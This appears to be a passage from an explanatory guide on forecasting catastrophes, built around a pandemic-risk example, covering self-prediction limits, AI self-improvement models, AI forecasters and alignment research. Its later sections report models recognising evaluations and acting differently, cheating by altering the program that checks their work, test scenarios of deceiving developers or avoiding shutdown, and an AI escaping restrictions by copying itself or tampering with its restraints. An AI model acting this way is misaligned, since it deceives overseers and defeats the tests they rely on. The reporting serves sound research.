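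The modellers in the running example could use the Hub's approach on smaller outbreaks. They would publish projections with and without specified measures, then rerun the model with the measures each country actually took. They could test different projections against countries that responded differently, provided they allowed for other differences between those countries. But even a model that passed these tests would have to remain valid for as long as the government ran its programme, and the Hub's assumptions often failed within months.

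## Check whether the forecaster is part of what it forecasts

Self-inclusion means that the forecaster or its forecast is part of the system being forecast. This sets a limit on prediction that better data and faster computers can't remove.

The problem appears even in a machine that only prints 0 or 1. Before it prints, someone types in a prediction of the next digit, and the machine prints the other one. An onlooker who sees the prediction can easily tell what the machine will print. But nobody can type in a correct prediction, even though nothing about the machine is random or hidden.

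People usually react to a forecast more mildly than this, so a self-consistent forecast often exists. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about how far what is true of the machine also applies to people and to the world as a whole.

### Popper and MacKay

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the entire future. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper objected that a real predictor would have to be a physical machine inside the world, and that no such machine could predict everything about itself, even if the world obeyed Newton's laws.

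Popper argued that a machine needs a complete record of its present state to calculate its own future, but storing the record changes that state. The record then needs an addition, which changes the state again. He compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel, who takes a year to describe the first day of his life and falls further behind the longer he writes. Popper also drew on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

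Izolda Takács, who traces the argument from Popper to later writers, concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. Her conclusion holds only if determinism means that someone inside the world could predict everything. The machine that prints the opposite of the digit typed into it is deterministic, although nobody can type in a correct prediction of what it will print.

In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar argument to human choices. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain and predicts that she will choose tea. Anna's beliefs depend on her brain, so if she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined. The prediction may be correct as long as she doesn't hear it, but that doesn't oblige her to believe it. MacKay concluded that her choice is open from her point of view even if an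 observer can predict it.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises MacKay for claiming that a prediction can't account for its effect on the person who learns it. Engineers have well-established methods for allowing for such effects, and a self-consistent forecast also allows for them. But this doesn't refute a weaker version of MacKay's claim, that someone makes no mistake by disbelieving a prediction that is correct only if they believe it.

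### A race to finish the calculation

Anna could also defeat a prediction that nobody tells her, if she can work it out. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagines a chooser who wants above all to do something other than what the predictor expects. She has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies before she chooses. If the information implied that she would take the train, she would work this out and drive instead. The information must therefore imply either nothing about her choice or something false.

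Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the predictor has no correct prediction to keep secret. Predicting frequencies doesn't help much either. If the predictor concludes that she will drive on 30 percent of days, Scriven says she can drive on 70 percent. Subtracting from 100 doesn't work if the prediction is 50 percent, but she could pick some other figure. However, if she has only two options and two observers predict different ones, one of them will be right, even if only by luck.

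Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly relied on the premise that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including her calculations, while she has to repeat the predictor's.

Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need 10 more steps of calculation than the other has. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, the chooser needs 1,010, but if she has 1,010, the predictor needs 1,020, so they can't both have enough. If the predictor finishes and she doesn't, she never learns which choice to avoid, and the prediction succeeds. If the predictor can't finish, it can only guess what she will choose.

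For any given predictor, there could be a chooser whose choice it fails to predict, but for any given chooser, there could also be a predictor that succeeds. Scriven needed a single chooser who could defeat every possible predictor. Giving her unlimited time doesn't fix his argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and if either finished calculating, the other could as well. Unless Scriven's premise is true after all, both would calculate forever.

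Lewis and Richardson's reply seems right for secret predictions, but it doesn't help a forecaster who publishes. Publication gives the chooser the result of the calculation, so she can contradict it with almost no computing power, as the machine that prints the opposite digit does.

### Wolpert's proof

David Wolpert removed motives and computing power from the argument altogether. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts with every possible history of the universe that fits the laws of physics. An inference device is anything in that universe with two features:

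- a **setup**, which includes the question it has to answer and any information it receives
- an **answer**, which is yes in some histories and no in others.

The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?" The answer must be correct in every history with that setup.

A tiny universe with only three possible histories, adapted from one of Wolpert's examples, shows what this means:

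| History | Setup | Device's answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | Dry |
| 2 | B | No | Dry |
| 3 | A | No | Wet |

With setup A, the device correctly answers "Will it be dry?" in both histories where that setup occurs. With setup B, it correctly answers "Will it be wet?" in the only history where that setup occurs. The device therefore infers the weather. This is a generous standard, since setup B works only because it never occurs in wet weather, and Wolpert notes that a device gets credit even if it is right by accident. His result is stronger for it, because a device that fails an easy test would also fail a harder one.

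The device can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it says yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no, and if it says no, it is wrong because the correct answer was yes. It fails in all three histories, and would fail in any universe. Every device therefore has at least one quantity it can't infer, which is its own answer. This is called a diagonal argument, after a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

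The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or computer speed. It would hold even if the scientists included the correct answer in the setup, because the device would still have to give an answer of its own.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose the device will display its answer at 11 o'clock, in a deterministic universe where different states never merge into one. The laws of physics determine where every state in which the display reads "yes" at 11 will lead by noon. If the device is asked whether the universe will be outside that set of resulting states at noon, the true answer is yes exactly when the device says no.

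Wolpert proved a similar result, that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. Suppose one forecasting team has to say whether a second team will answer yes, while the second has to say whether the first will answer no. If the first team is right, the two answers are the same, and if the second is right, they differ, so at least one team must be wrong.

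### What the proof leaves standing

The proof shows that even in a deterministic world, no predictor can be guaranteed to be right about everything in that world, including itself, but it rules out very little else.

A forecaster can still be right nearly all the time, because the proof guarantees failure only on questions whose answers depend on the forecaster's answer in a way that makes it wrong. Wolpert showed that for each quantity, some possible device can infer it, though it may not be one that anyone has. He adds that the limits often don't matter in practice, since nobody needs one device to infer everything.

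The limits become weaker still when a forecaster only has to be probably right. Wolpert gives an example in which two devices infer each other almost perfectly, because the combinations of setups that would cause errors are very unlikely. A stricter limit applies if the setups are statistically independent. If each device also has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4 on Wolpert's scale, where 0 can mean pure guessing and 1 means always right. At that limit, each device could always be right about one question and guess at the other, making it right 75 percent of the time on average.

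Keeping a prediction from the system also works, unless the system can reconstruct it, as Scriven's chooser does. An observer can predict the machine's next digit by working out what someone will type, reversing it, and sealing the result. This observer is outside the machine but still inside the universe, so there will be some other question it can't answer correctly.

### A design for a machine that refutes its predictor

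Wolpert's proof shows that a contradiction exists but doesn't construct one. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, an August 2026 preprint by Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, describes an experiment that would produce a contradiction for any predictor that follows fixed rules and finishes by a known deadline.

The argument starts from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a computer program can use a complete description of itself. The experiment's controller gives the predictor a full description of the experiment so that it can predict which of two detectors will record a particle of light. The controller then adjusts the equipment to send the particle to the other detector, so with ideal equipment the prediction is always wrong.

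The optical experiment is a proposal, but its result is believable without a laboratory test. Wani and colleagues say that the contradiction has nothing to do with quantum randomness and that ordinary computing could produce it in principle. More usefully, they point out that the contradiction requires a path from the experiment's description, through the predictor, to a control that can change the outcome during the same run. They call a system "Gödel-safe" if it blocks that path. Its operators can still use the prediction to plan later runs.

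A government could do something similar by fixing its budget before it sees the year's forecast. The forecast then couldn't change that year's spending, but the government would also have to ignore a warning that arrived in time.

### What it costs to include the simulator

A separate argument concerns cost. Suppose a simulation of the world has to include the computer that runs it. Let *C* be the total cost of the simulation and *R* the cost of modelling everything except the simulator. (*R* here is a cost, not the reaction to a forecast.) If modelling the simulator in full costs as much as running it, then

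*C* = *R* + *C*

A computer cannot fully simulate a world that contains itself unless modelling the rest of that world takes no computation. The simulated computer would have to run a simulation containing another computer, and so on without end.

The problem disappears if the modellers represent the simulator less fully. If that takes a fraction *k* of the cost of running it, then *C* = *R* + *kC*, so *C* = *R*/(1 − *k*):

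| Cost of representing the simulator, as a share of running it | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11*R* |
| 50 percent | 2*R* |
| 90 percent | 10*R* |
| 99 percent | 100*R* |
| 100 percent | Impossible |

A rough representation is therefore cheap, and only the last few percent of detail are ruinous.

The argument assumes that the only way to find out what the simulator will do is to run it, but many programs have a shortcut. For example, a formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, so we can know that a program that adds them will print 500,000,500,000 without running it. A forecaster can also find a self-consistent forecast by solving an equation, without simulating itself simulating itself. But a large simulation with many interacting parts may have no known shortcut.

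Running the simulator takes more computation than describing it. Kleene's theorem shows that a finite program can use its own complete description, so Popper's comparison with Tristram Shandy applies to a machine that records every change in its state, but not to one that only needs its own code. A reviewer of Popper's later book, *The Open Universe*, argued in the London Review of Books that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to predict all of it. That rules out Laplace's intellect, but a pandemic forecaster doesn't need to know the position of every atom.

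### Ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is to represent the forecaster coarsely. A pandemic model could treat the agency that runs it as an office that publishes a figure every month, is often wrong by a certain amount and sometimes reports late. This leaves out anything that depends on the agency's inner workings, such as a software bug that appears only during a very large outbreak.

Modellers can go further and replace the forecaster with a response function, such as the rule that linked the published forecast to the chance of disaster in the outbreak example. The model then needs only the published number, however complicated the process that produced it. But the rule is only as accurate as the evidence on how people react, and it can't represent someone who studies the forecaster's methods to defeat them.

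In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, one of the more formal approaches to reasoners that must reason about themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above some threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

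That exception avoids the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If 1 were more likely, the oracle would have to return yes, and the program would print 0. If 0 were more likely, the oracle would have to return no, and the program would print 1. The oracle can be consistent only by returning yes half the time, so that the program prints each digit half the time.

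A reflective oracle doesn't give certain answers about such programs, and no ordinary computer can fully implement one. A computer can calculate a series of estimates that eventually settle on the oracle's probabilities, but it can't determine when they have settled.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can in principle run on an ordinary computer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own later probabilities, and revises them as it calculates. It treats the probabilities as prices for bets and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If each statement in a series is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below 50 percent, the algorithm's probabilities for those statements approach 50 percent.

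The known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow for practical forecasting, and its main guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Both approaches show that a forecaster can reason about itself without contradiction. But if a system always does the opposite of what is forecast, they can give only a 50% probability, which wouldn't help a government decide what to do.

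### When the limit matters

The logical limit is negligible for the pandemic forecast in the running example. The computer that runs the simulation has no effect on viruses, and its forecast can affect the pandemic only if people react to it. The proof rules out a guarantee of being right about everything, but the modellers had no such guarantee, since they already allow a 10 percent chance that their model is unsound.

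Modellers can check whether to include the forecaster by running the simulation with different published figures and seeing whether the resulting risk changes. If only the government reacts, publishing a figure of 1 or 3 in 10,000 a year leads to the same risk, because both are too low for the government to buy the preventive programme. The modellers can then leave the forecaster out. If the figure is near the point where the programme breaks even, they should include the government's response, which they can do in one line of code without simulating the simulation itself.

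The limit matters more when people see the forecast before the event, small differences in the forecast change what they do, and much of the system consists of forecasters predicting one another. Two nuclear powers could be in this position during a crisis if each has a system for predicting whether the other is about to attack and is more likely to strike first when it expects an attack. A full model of one side would have to include its model of the other, which contains a model of the first. Wolpert's result for two devices implies that the two systems can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Analysts can still estimate the danger from each system's false alarm rate and response rules, as long as they don't treat the systems as independent.

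Forecasters more often go wrong by leaving themselves out of the forecast. In the 1980s many American investors used a computer-guided strategy called portfolio insurance, which sold more shares as prices fell. It worked only if its users could sell without moving the market much. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth, and a presidential commission concluded that selling by these investors had made the crash worse. A rough estimate of how many investors used the strategy, and how much they would all try to sell on the same day, would have been enough to show the danger.

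## Model a future that contains AI systems

The pandemic model in the running example contains no AI systems, although the government's preventive programme could run for decades. In that time AI might help someone design a dangerous virus, or help researchers produce a vaccine within weeks. The modellers might also use AI systems to make the forecast. Later AI systems may learn from that forecast, because companies train them on published text. Finding out how an AI system would behave requires testing it, which is harder if it can recognise the test.

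### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play as well as it does by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict the program's moves reliably, but can be almost certain that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

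Chess ratings quantify this confidence. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses only the results of earlier games, with no information about how either player thinks.

Ratings can predict who will win a chess game because the rules are fixed, everyone knows what the program is trying to achieve, and thousands of games supply the ratings. Modellers have none of these advantages with an AI system that is far more capable than people and acts in the wider world. They may not know its goal, and predicting that it will achieve that goal tells them little about what happens to anyone else. Ability also doesn't guarantee success, since even the best chess program loses if it starts with only a king. Estimating what money, computers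 and laboratories an AI system could obtain is often more useful than guessing its plan.

### When AI improves AI

How able AI systems become depends partly on how much they speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduce this feedback to three quantities:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
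- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

They multiply the three together. Progress keeps accelerating without companies adding more people or computers if the product is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and set the third quantity at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index adds more than about 15 percent (1/6.5) to research effort.

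The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

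That conclusion depends on which published estimate they use for the improvement in algorithms. The following table keeps the growth in research effort at threefold a year and changes only that estimate:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The paper gives all three estimates. With the highest, a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough, which would reverse the conclusion. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4 percent a point, which meets none of the thresholds. The existing data therefore can't settle the question.

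Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemic models, the reproduction number. It shows whether one improvement in AI leads to further improvements larger or smaller than itself:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could speed up research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev gives today's AI a capability of 0 and the limit of current methods a capability of 1, then places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Changing only *a* gives very different futures:

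| Value of *a* | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev says these runs are not probabilistic forecasts. Nobody has measured *a*, and he chose the 24 years in the first row to match surveys of experts. The table still shows that the wait for superintelligence is much more sensitive to *a* than the wait for human-level AI is.

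Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold when no single company does. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.7, but the pair's is 1.1. A modeller who studied the companies separately would wrongly conclude that improvements fade away.

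Both models leave out a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues themselves note one omission, that AI may help with only part of the work. If training a system has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and no further. AI could also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming much better at medicine or engineering. For forecasting a catastrophe, the larger omission is what AI systems do with their abilities. The models can help estimate how soon very capable AI might arrive, but not whether it would harm anyone.

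### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked in *Extinction Risks from AI* what a model must contain to help anyone judge whether AI might destroy humanity. They examined the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but took no position on whether it is true.

Their method is easier to see in their example of a rocket. Bob claims that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that claim, however accurate it is in other ways. Kovarik and colleagues worked through the argument about AI in the same way:

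| Step in the argument | What a model must allow | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly | Ideas such as "human" and "harm" are not basic parts of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take resources | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre whose walls and furniture can't change |
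| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI would escape its restrictions | The AI has at least one way round them | A copy of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The AI could meet the last condition by influencing people or other agents, copying itself, tampering with its restraints, or using some process its designers didn't know about. The modellers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate for its subject. For example, chess is a poor model of medieval war, even though it models the game itself perfectly.

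To prove anything with the model, experts would also have to find a strategy for each of the AI's goals and show that it is close to the best possible. They can do this for simple problems and some forms of poker. But every condition in the table makes the model harder to solve, and the real world, which meets all four, is too complicated for anyone to solve.

Experiments could replace proof, but they might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that existing scientific methods might be unable to establish whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

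The conflict may be less severe than that. It depends on the impression, which the paper doesn't prove, that any model meeting the conditions will be too complicated to solve. The paper also accepts that a model nobody can solve could still be useful for running experiments. Climate scientists already use models this way.

Researchers could also study the argument's steps separately. An experiment on whether AI agents get round restrictions doesn't need to represent extinction. But the steps may interact, so combining the results would be as hard as combining tests of the parts of a pandemic model. The argument also assumes unlimited pursuit of a goal, so even proving it would not show how powerful a real AI system would have to be before it became dangerous.

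### How good AI forecasters are

The government could ask AI systems for the probability of a pandemic instead of building a model. They have become good forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares how well people and AI systems predict future events. In October 2025, after adjustment for question difficulty, the best AI system had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute calculated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

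AI systems have also entered contests designed for people. In summer 2025 a system built by Mantic, a British company, came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament.

FutureX compares AI systems on new questions every week. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, report that their system, which learns from its earlier forecasts once the outcomes are known, ranked first for three weeks in a row. They also ran their own test of 23 combinations of language model and forecasting software on events due the next day. On multiple-choice questions, all 23 were between 69.5 and 73.8 percent accurate, and theirs was not always the most accurate. Its advantage came mostly from better probabilities and, with some language models, narrower ranges for numbers. Another AI system looked up the outcomes and scored the answers, so any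 mistakes it made would have affected the results.

Many researchers instead test AI forecasters on past events, which is faster but can make the forecasters look better than they are. If a model was trained on text from 2026, that text may include the result of a 2025 election. Testing the model only on events from after its training helps, but a model that can search the web may find a page updated after the event. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a test in 2026 includes only questions whose answers are known, and one asks whether a certain bank will fail before 2030. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Daniel Paleka and colleagues described several leaks of this kind in 2025.

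Even a fair test of this sort is more like forecasting the weather, while forecasting a catastrophe is more like forecasting the climate. Errors in very small probabilities barely affect the usual score, which is based on squared error. If the true annual risk of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 4 in 10,000 has an expected squared error only 0.00000009 higher than one who says 1 in 10,000. The fourfold difference between their estimates would change the government's decision, but it wouldn't show up in the results of any forecasting contest.

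### Many forecasters with the same mistake

Averaging many people's forecasts often works well because their errors partly cancel. AI models' errors cancel less if companies train the models on similar text by similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one widely used test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Suppose *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance *v*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average is

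*v*[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten forecasters reduce the variance to a tenth of *v*. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters reduce it only to 0.55*v*, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5*v*, so a thousand such forecasters are about as good as two independent ones.

In the running example, a second argument with independent flaws lowered the corrected risk from 1.9 to about 1.1 in 10,000. A second AI model trained on the same papers may share all the flaws of the first. If so, the corrected risk should stay at 1.9 in 10,000, even if both models' estimates are 1 in 10,000.

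### Societies made of language models

AI systems could also play the people inside a simulation. Each simulated person would be a language model instructed to act like a particular individual, rather than an agent following fixed rules. This is attractive for simulating pandemics, because modellers need to know who will stay at home, and fixed rules represent that badly.

The evidence is encouraging for surveys. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them would. On a standard social survey, the model predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects.

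Language models do worse at imitating how people reason about one another. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra, so each tries to guess how far ahead the other is thinking. Yuan Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the language-model methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of people's choices. This matters for simulating a pandemic, because vaccine uptake and panic buying depend on people's guesses about what others will do.

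In 2023, Ross Williams and colleagues simulated an epidemic by asking a language model each day whether each resident of an imaginary town would stay at home. Residents stayed at home more when they felt ill or heard that cases were rising, and infections came in waves. These results are believable, but they are weak evidence that the method can predict a new pandemic, because the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Covid. An out-of-sample test would need an outbreak absent from that data. If one language model simulates every resident, the residents will also share its quirks.

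### A forecasting system for the planet

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes combining all of these methods in one worldwide system. Any person, institution or AI model could register a forecast with its evidence, its conditions and the other forecasts it relies on. Simulations would combine the forecasts into several possible futures, which the public could search. The system has not been built. The paper says it would have to manage model monoculture (too many similar models) and the effect of forecasts on events.

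Their best idea for handling shared errors is to record which forecasts depend on which others, so that the system doesn't count copies as independent forecasts. If 500 AI models all rely on one published estimate of how often viruses jump from animals to people, the record would show that the 500 forecasts contain only one estimate of that rate. But it can't reveal a dependence that nobody declared, such as two models having been trained on the same articles.

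Scoring forecasts for 2050 is harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest provisional scores, including peer prediction, which rewards forecasters based on how their answers relate to others' answers. This can work if the forecasters have different information. But if most of them are similar AI models, they may confirm one another's mistakes. A person who noticed a danger they had all missed might then get a low score for decades.

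In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about Beijing's weather and rush-hour traffic on the evening of 5 July 2050. No number of forecasters can predict that evening's weather, because weather is chaotic and forecasts of individual days lose their value within a few weeks. The system could at best give the range of weather expected in early July, and its answer would need to make that limit clear.

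### Forecasts that become training data

In pretraining, the longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. That text includes forecasts and stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that models will learn to behave like those systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, identical except for the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. They drew some of the scenarios from AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project.

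For about two-thirds of the scenarios, the researchers had also generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. They added these to two of the versions, making up about 1 percent of the training text. The other scenarios had no such documents. The versions chose the misaligned action this often:

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
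|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI can clearly affect a model's answers, but the harmful effect was small and did not extend to the other scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent doesn't show a preference for it. The 6-point rise also took an average of 2,780 documents about misaligned AI per scenario, far more text than any single forecast would add.

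The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which lasted through later training. After the models were trained as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary version. The version trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary version, though some versions given such documents only late in pretraining still chose it more often. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training and measure how much the results vary by chance. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

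Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of later training examples can outweigh a large amount of earlier training text. They first trained larger models on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about AI systems that choose ships for trade routes according to an ethical charter. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, one model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent.

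In conversation, that model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking an AI system about its values may not reveal how it will act. The setting was fictional and the training was simpler than a leading company's, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, both experiments suggest that developers' choices about training matter more than whether a forecaster publishes one alarming scenario.

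### Tests that the AI recognises

To include AI systems in a forecast, modellers need to know how those systems behave, and most of the evidence comes from tests. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it, can make that evidence misleading. A system might behave well only because it expects the testers to be watching, or behave badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

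In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI examined one of OpenAI's models during training. The share of test runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20 to 80 percent. These figures may understate how often the models recognised a test, because a model can do so without writing it down.

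Li and colleagues therefore measured this ability directly by showing 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asking which came from tests and which from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 89 percent of the time, and the weakest 76 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. The study measured what models can do when asked, not how often they think about the question unprompted or act on it.

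The evidence on whether AI models behave differently when they believe they are being tested is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much models' own values biased their answers, with and without a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias, so believing they are being tested can change what models do, although the size of the change suggests that most had not already assumed they were in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, which found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

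Suppose an AI system behaves well in 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, it probably misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar situations. But if it recognised 90 percent of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of its real tendencies, only the other 300 were informative, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises to 1 in 100.

### When a measurement depends on how cheating counts

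AI systems can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by changing the program that checks their work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs where the model cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

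The gap is so large because METR fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths and takes the length where the curve crosses 50 percent as the horizon. If a model honestly completes 60 percent of 8-hour tasks and 40 percent of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent at about 11 hours. If cheating raises those rates to 75 and 70 percent, the curve falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50 percent until about 166 hours. The estimated horizon grows about fifteenfold, mostly through extrapolation to tasks much longer than 16 hours.

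Counting a run as a success when the model cheated overstates its ability, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. But counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. The choice matters for forecasts based on the trend, since if time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

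### What modellers can do

The modellers in the running example can add AI as a separate set of conditions instead of trying to predict what a very capable system would do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI will soon let many more people create a pandemic virus, and that the annual risk from such people would then be 3 in 1,000. This adds 3 in 10,000 to the original forecast of 1 in 10,000, and at the total of 4 in 10,000 the preventive programme breaks even. But it breaks even only if it also halves the new risk, and checking farm animals for new viruses would do little about a virus made in a laboratory.

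AI could also weaken the case for the programme. If faster vaccines cut the loss from a pandemic from $100 trillion to $50 trillion, the programme would break even at 8 in 10,000 instead of 4. Modelling AI only as a danger will bias the result as much as leaving it out.

If modellers use AI forecasters, they should choose ones that work from different evidence, such as historical death tolls and laboratory measurements, and ask each for its reasons before it sees the others' answers. Testing these forecasters on new outbreaks would show how often they make the same mistake. If modellers use a language model to simulate people, they should compare the simulated behaviour with real behaviour in an outbreak that began after the model was trained, and repeat the simulation with a different language model.

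Forecasters shouldn't withhold a useful warning just because AI systems might learn from it, since the harmful effect that Tice and colleagues found was small and a warning can save lives. If a report contains detailed stories about AI systems doing harm, it can include a unique code that lets AI companies find the report and remove it from their training text, though this works only if the companies look for the code. Describing how a well-behaved system would act in the same situation may help more.

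When a forecast relies on tests of AI systems, the modellers should ask how many the system seemed to recognise as tests, and compare the results with records of real use. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they also need better isolation, as the break-ins during evaluations in 2026 showed. The modellers should then run the forecast with each plausible way of counting the runs in which the model cheated. If the government would make the same decision whether the time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, they don't need to settle which is right. Otherwise, they should ask METR for the individual runs and find out what the model did when it cheated.

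## Decide with a forecast that cannot be fully tested

The government in the running example will have to decide on its preventive programme without knowing whether the estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year is right, however well the modellers test the parts of their model. It could ask people for their own estimates, to replace the simulation or to cover what the simulation leaves out. People can weigh evidence that nobody has turned into equations, but their forecasts of catastrophes are just as hard to check.

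### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

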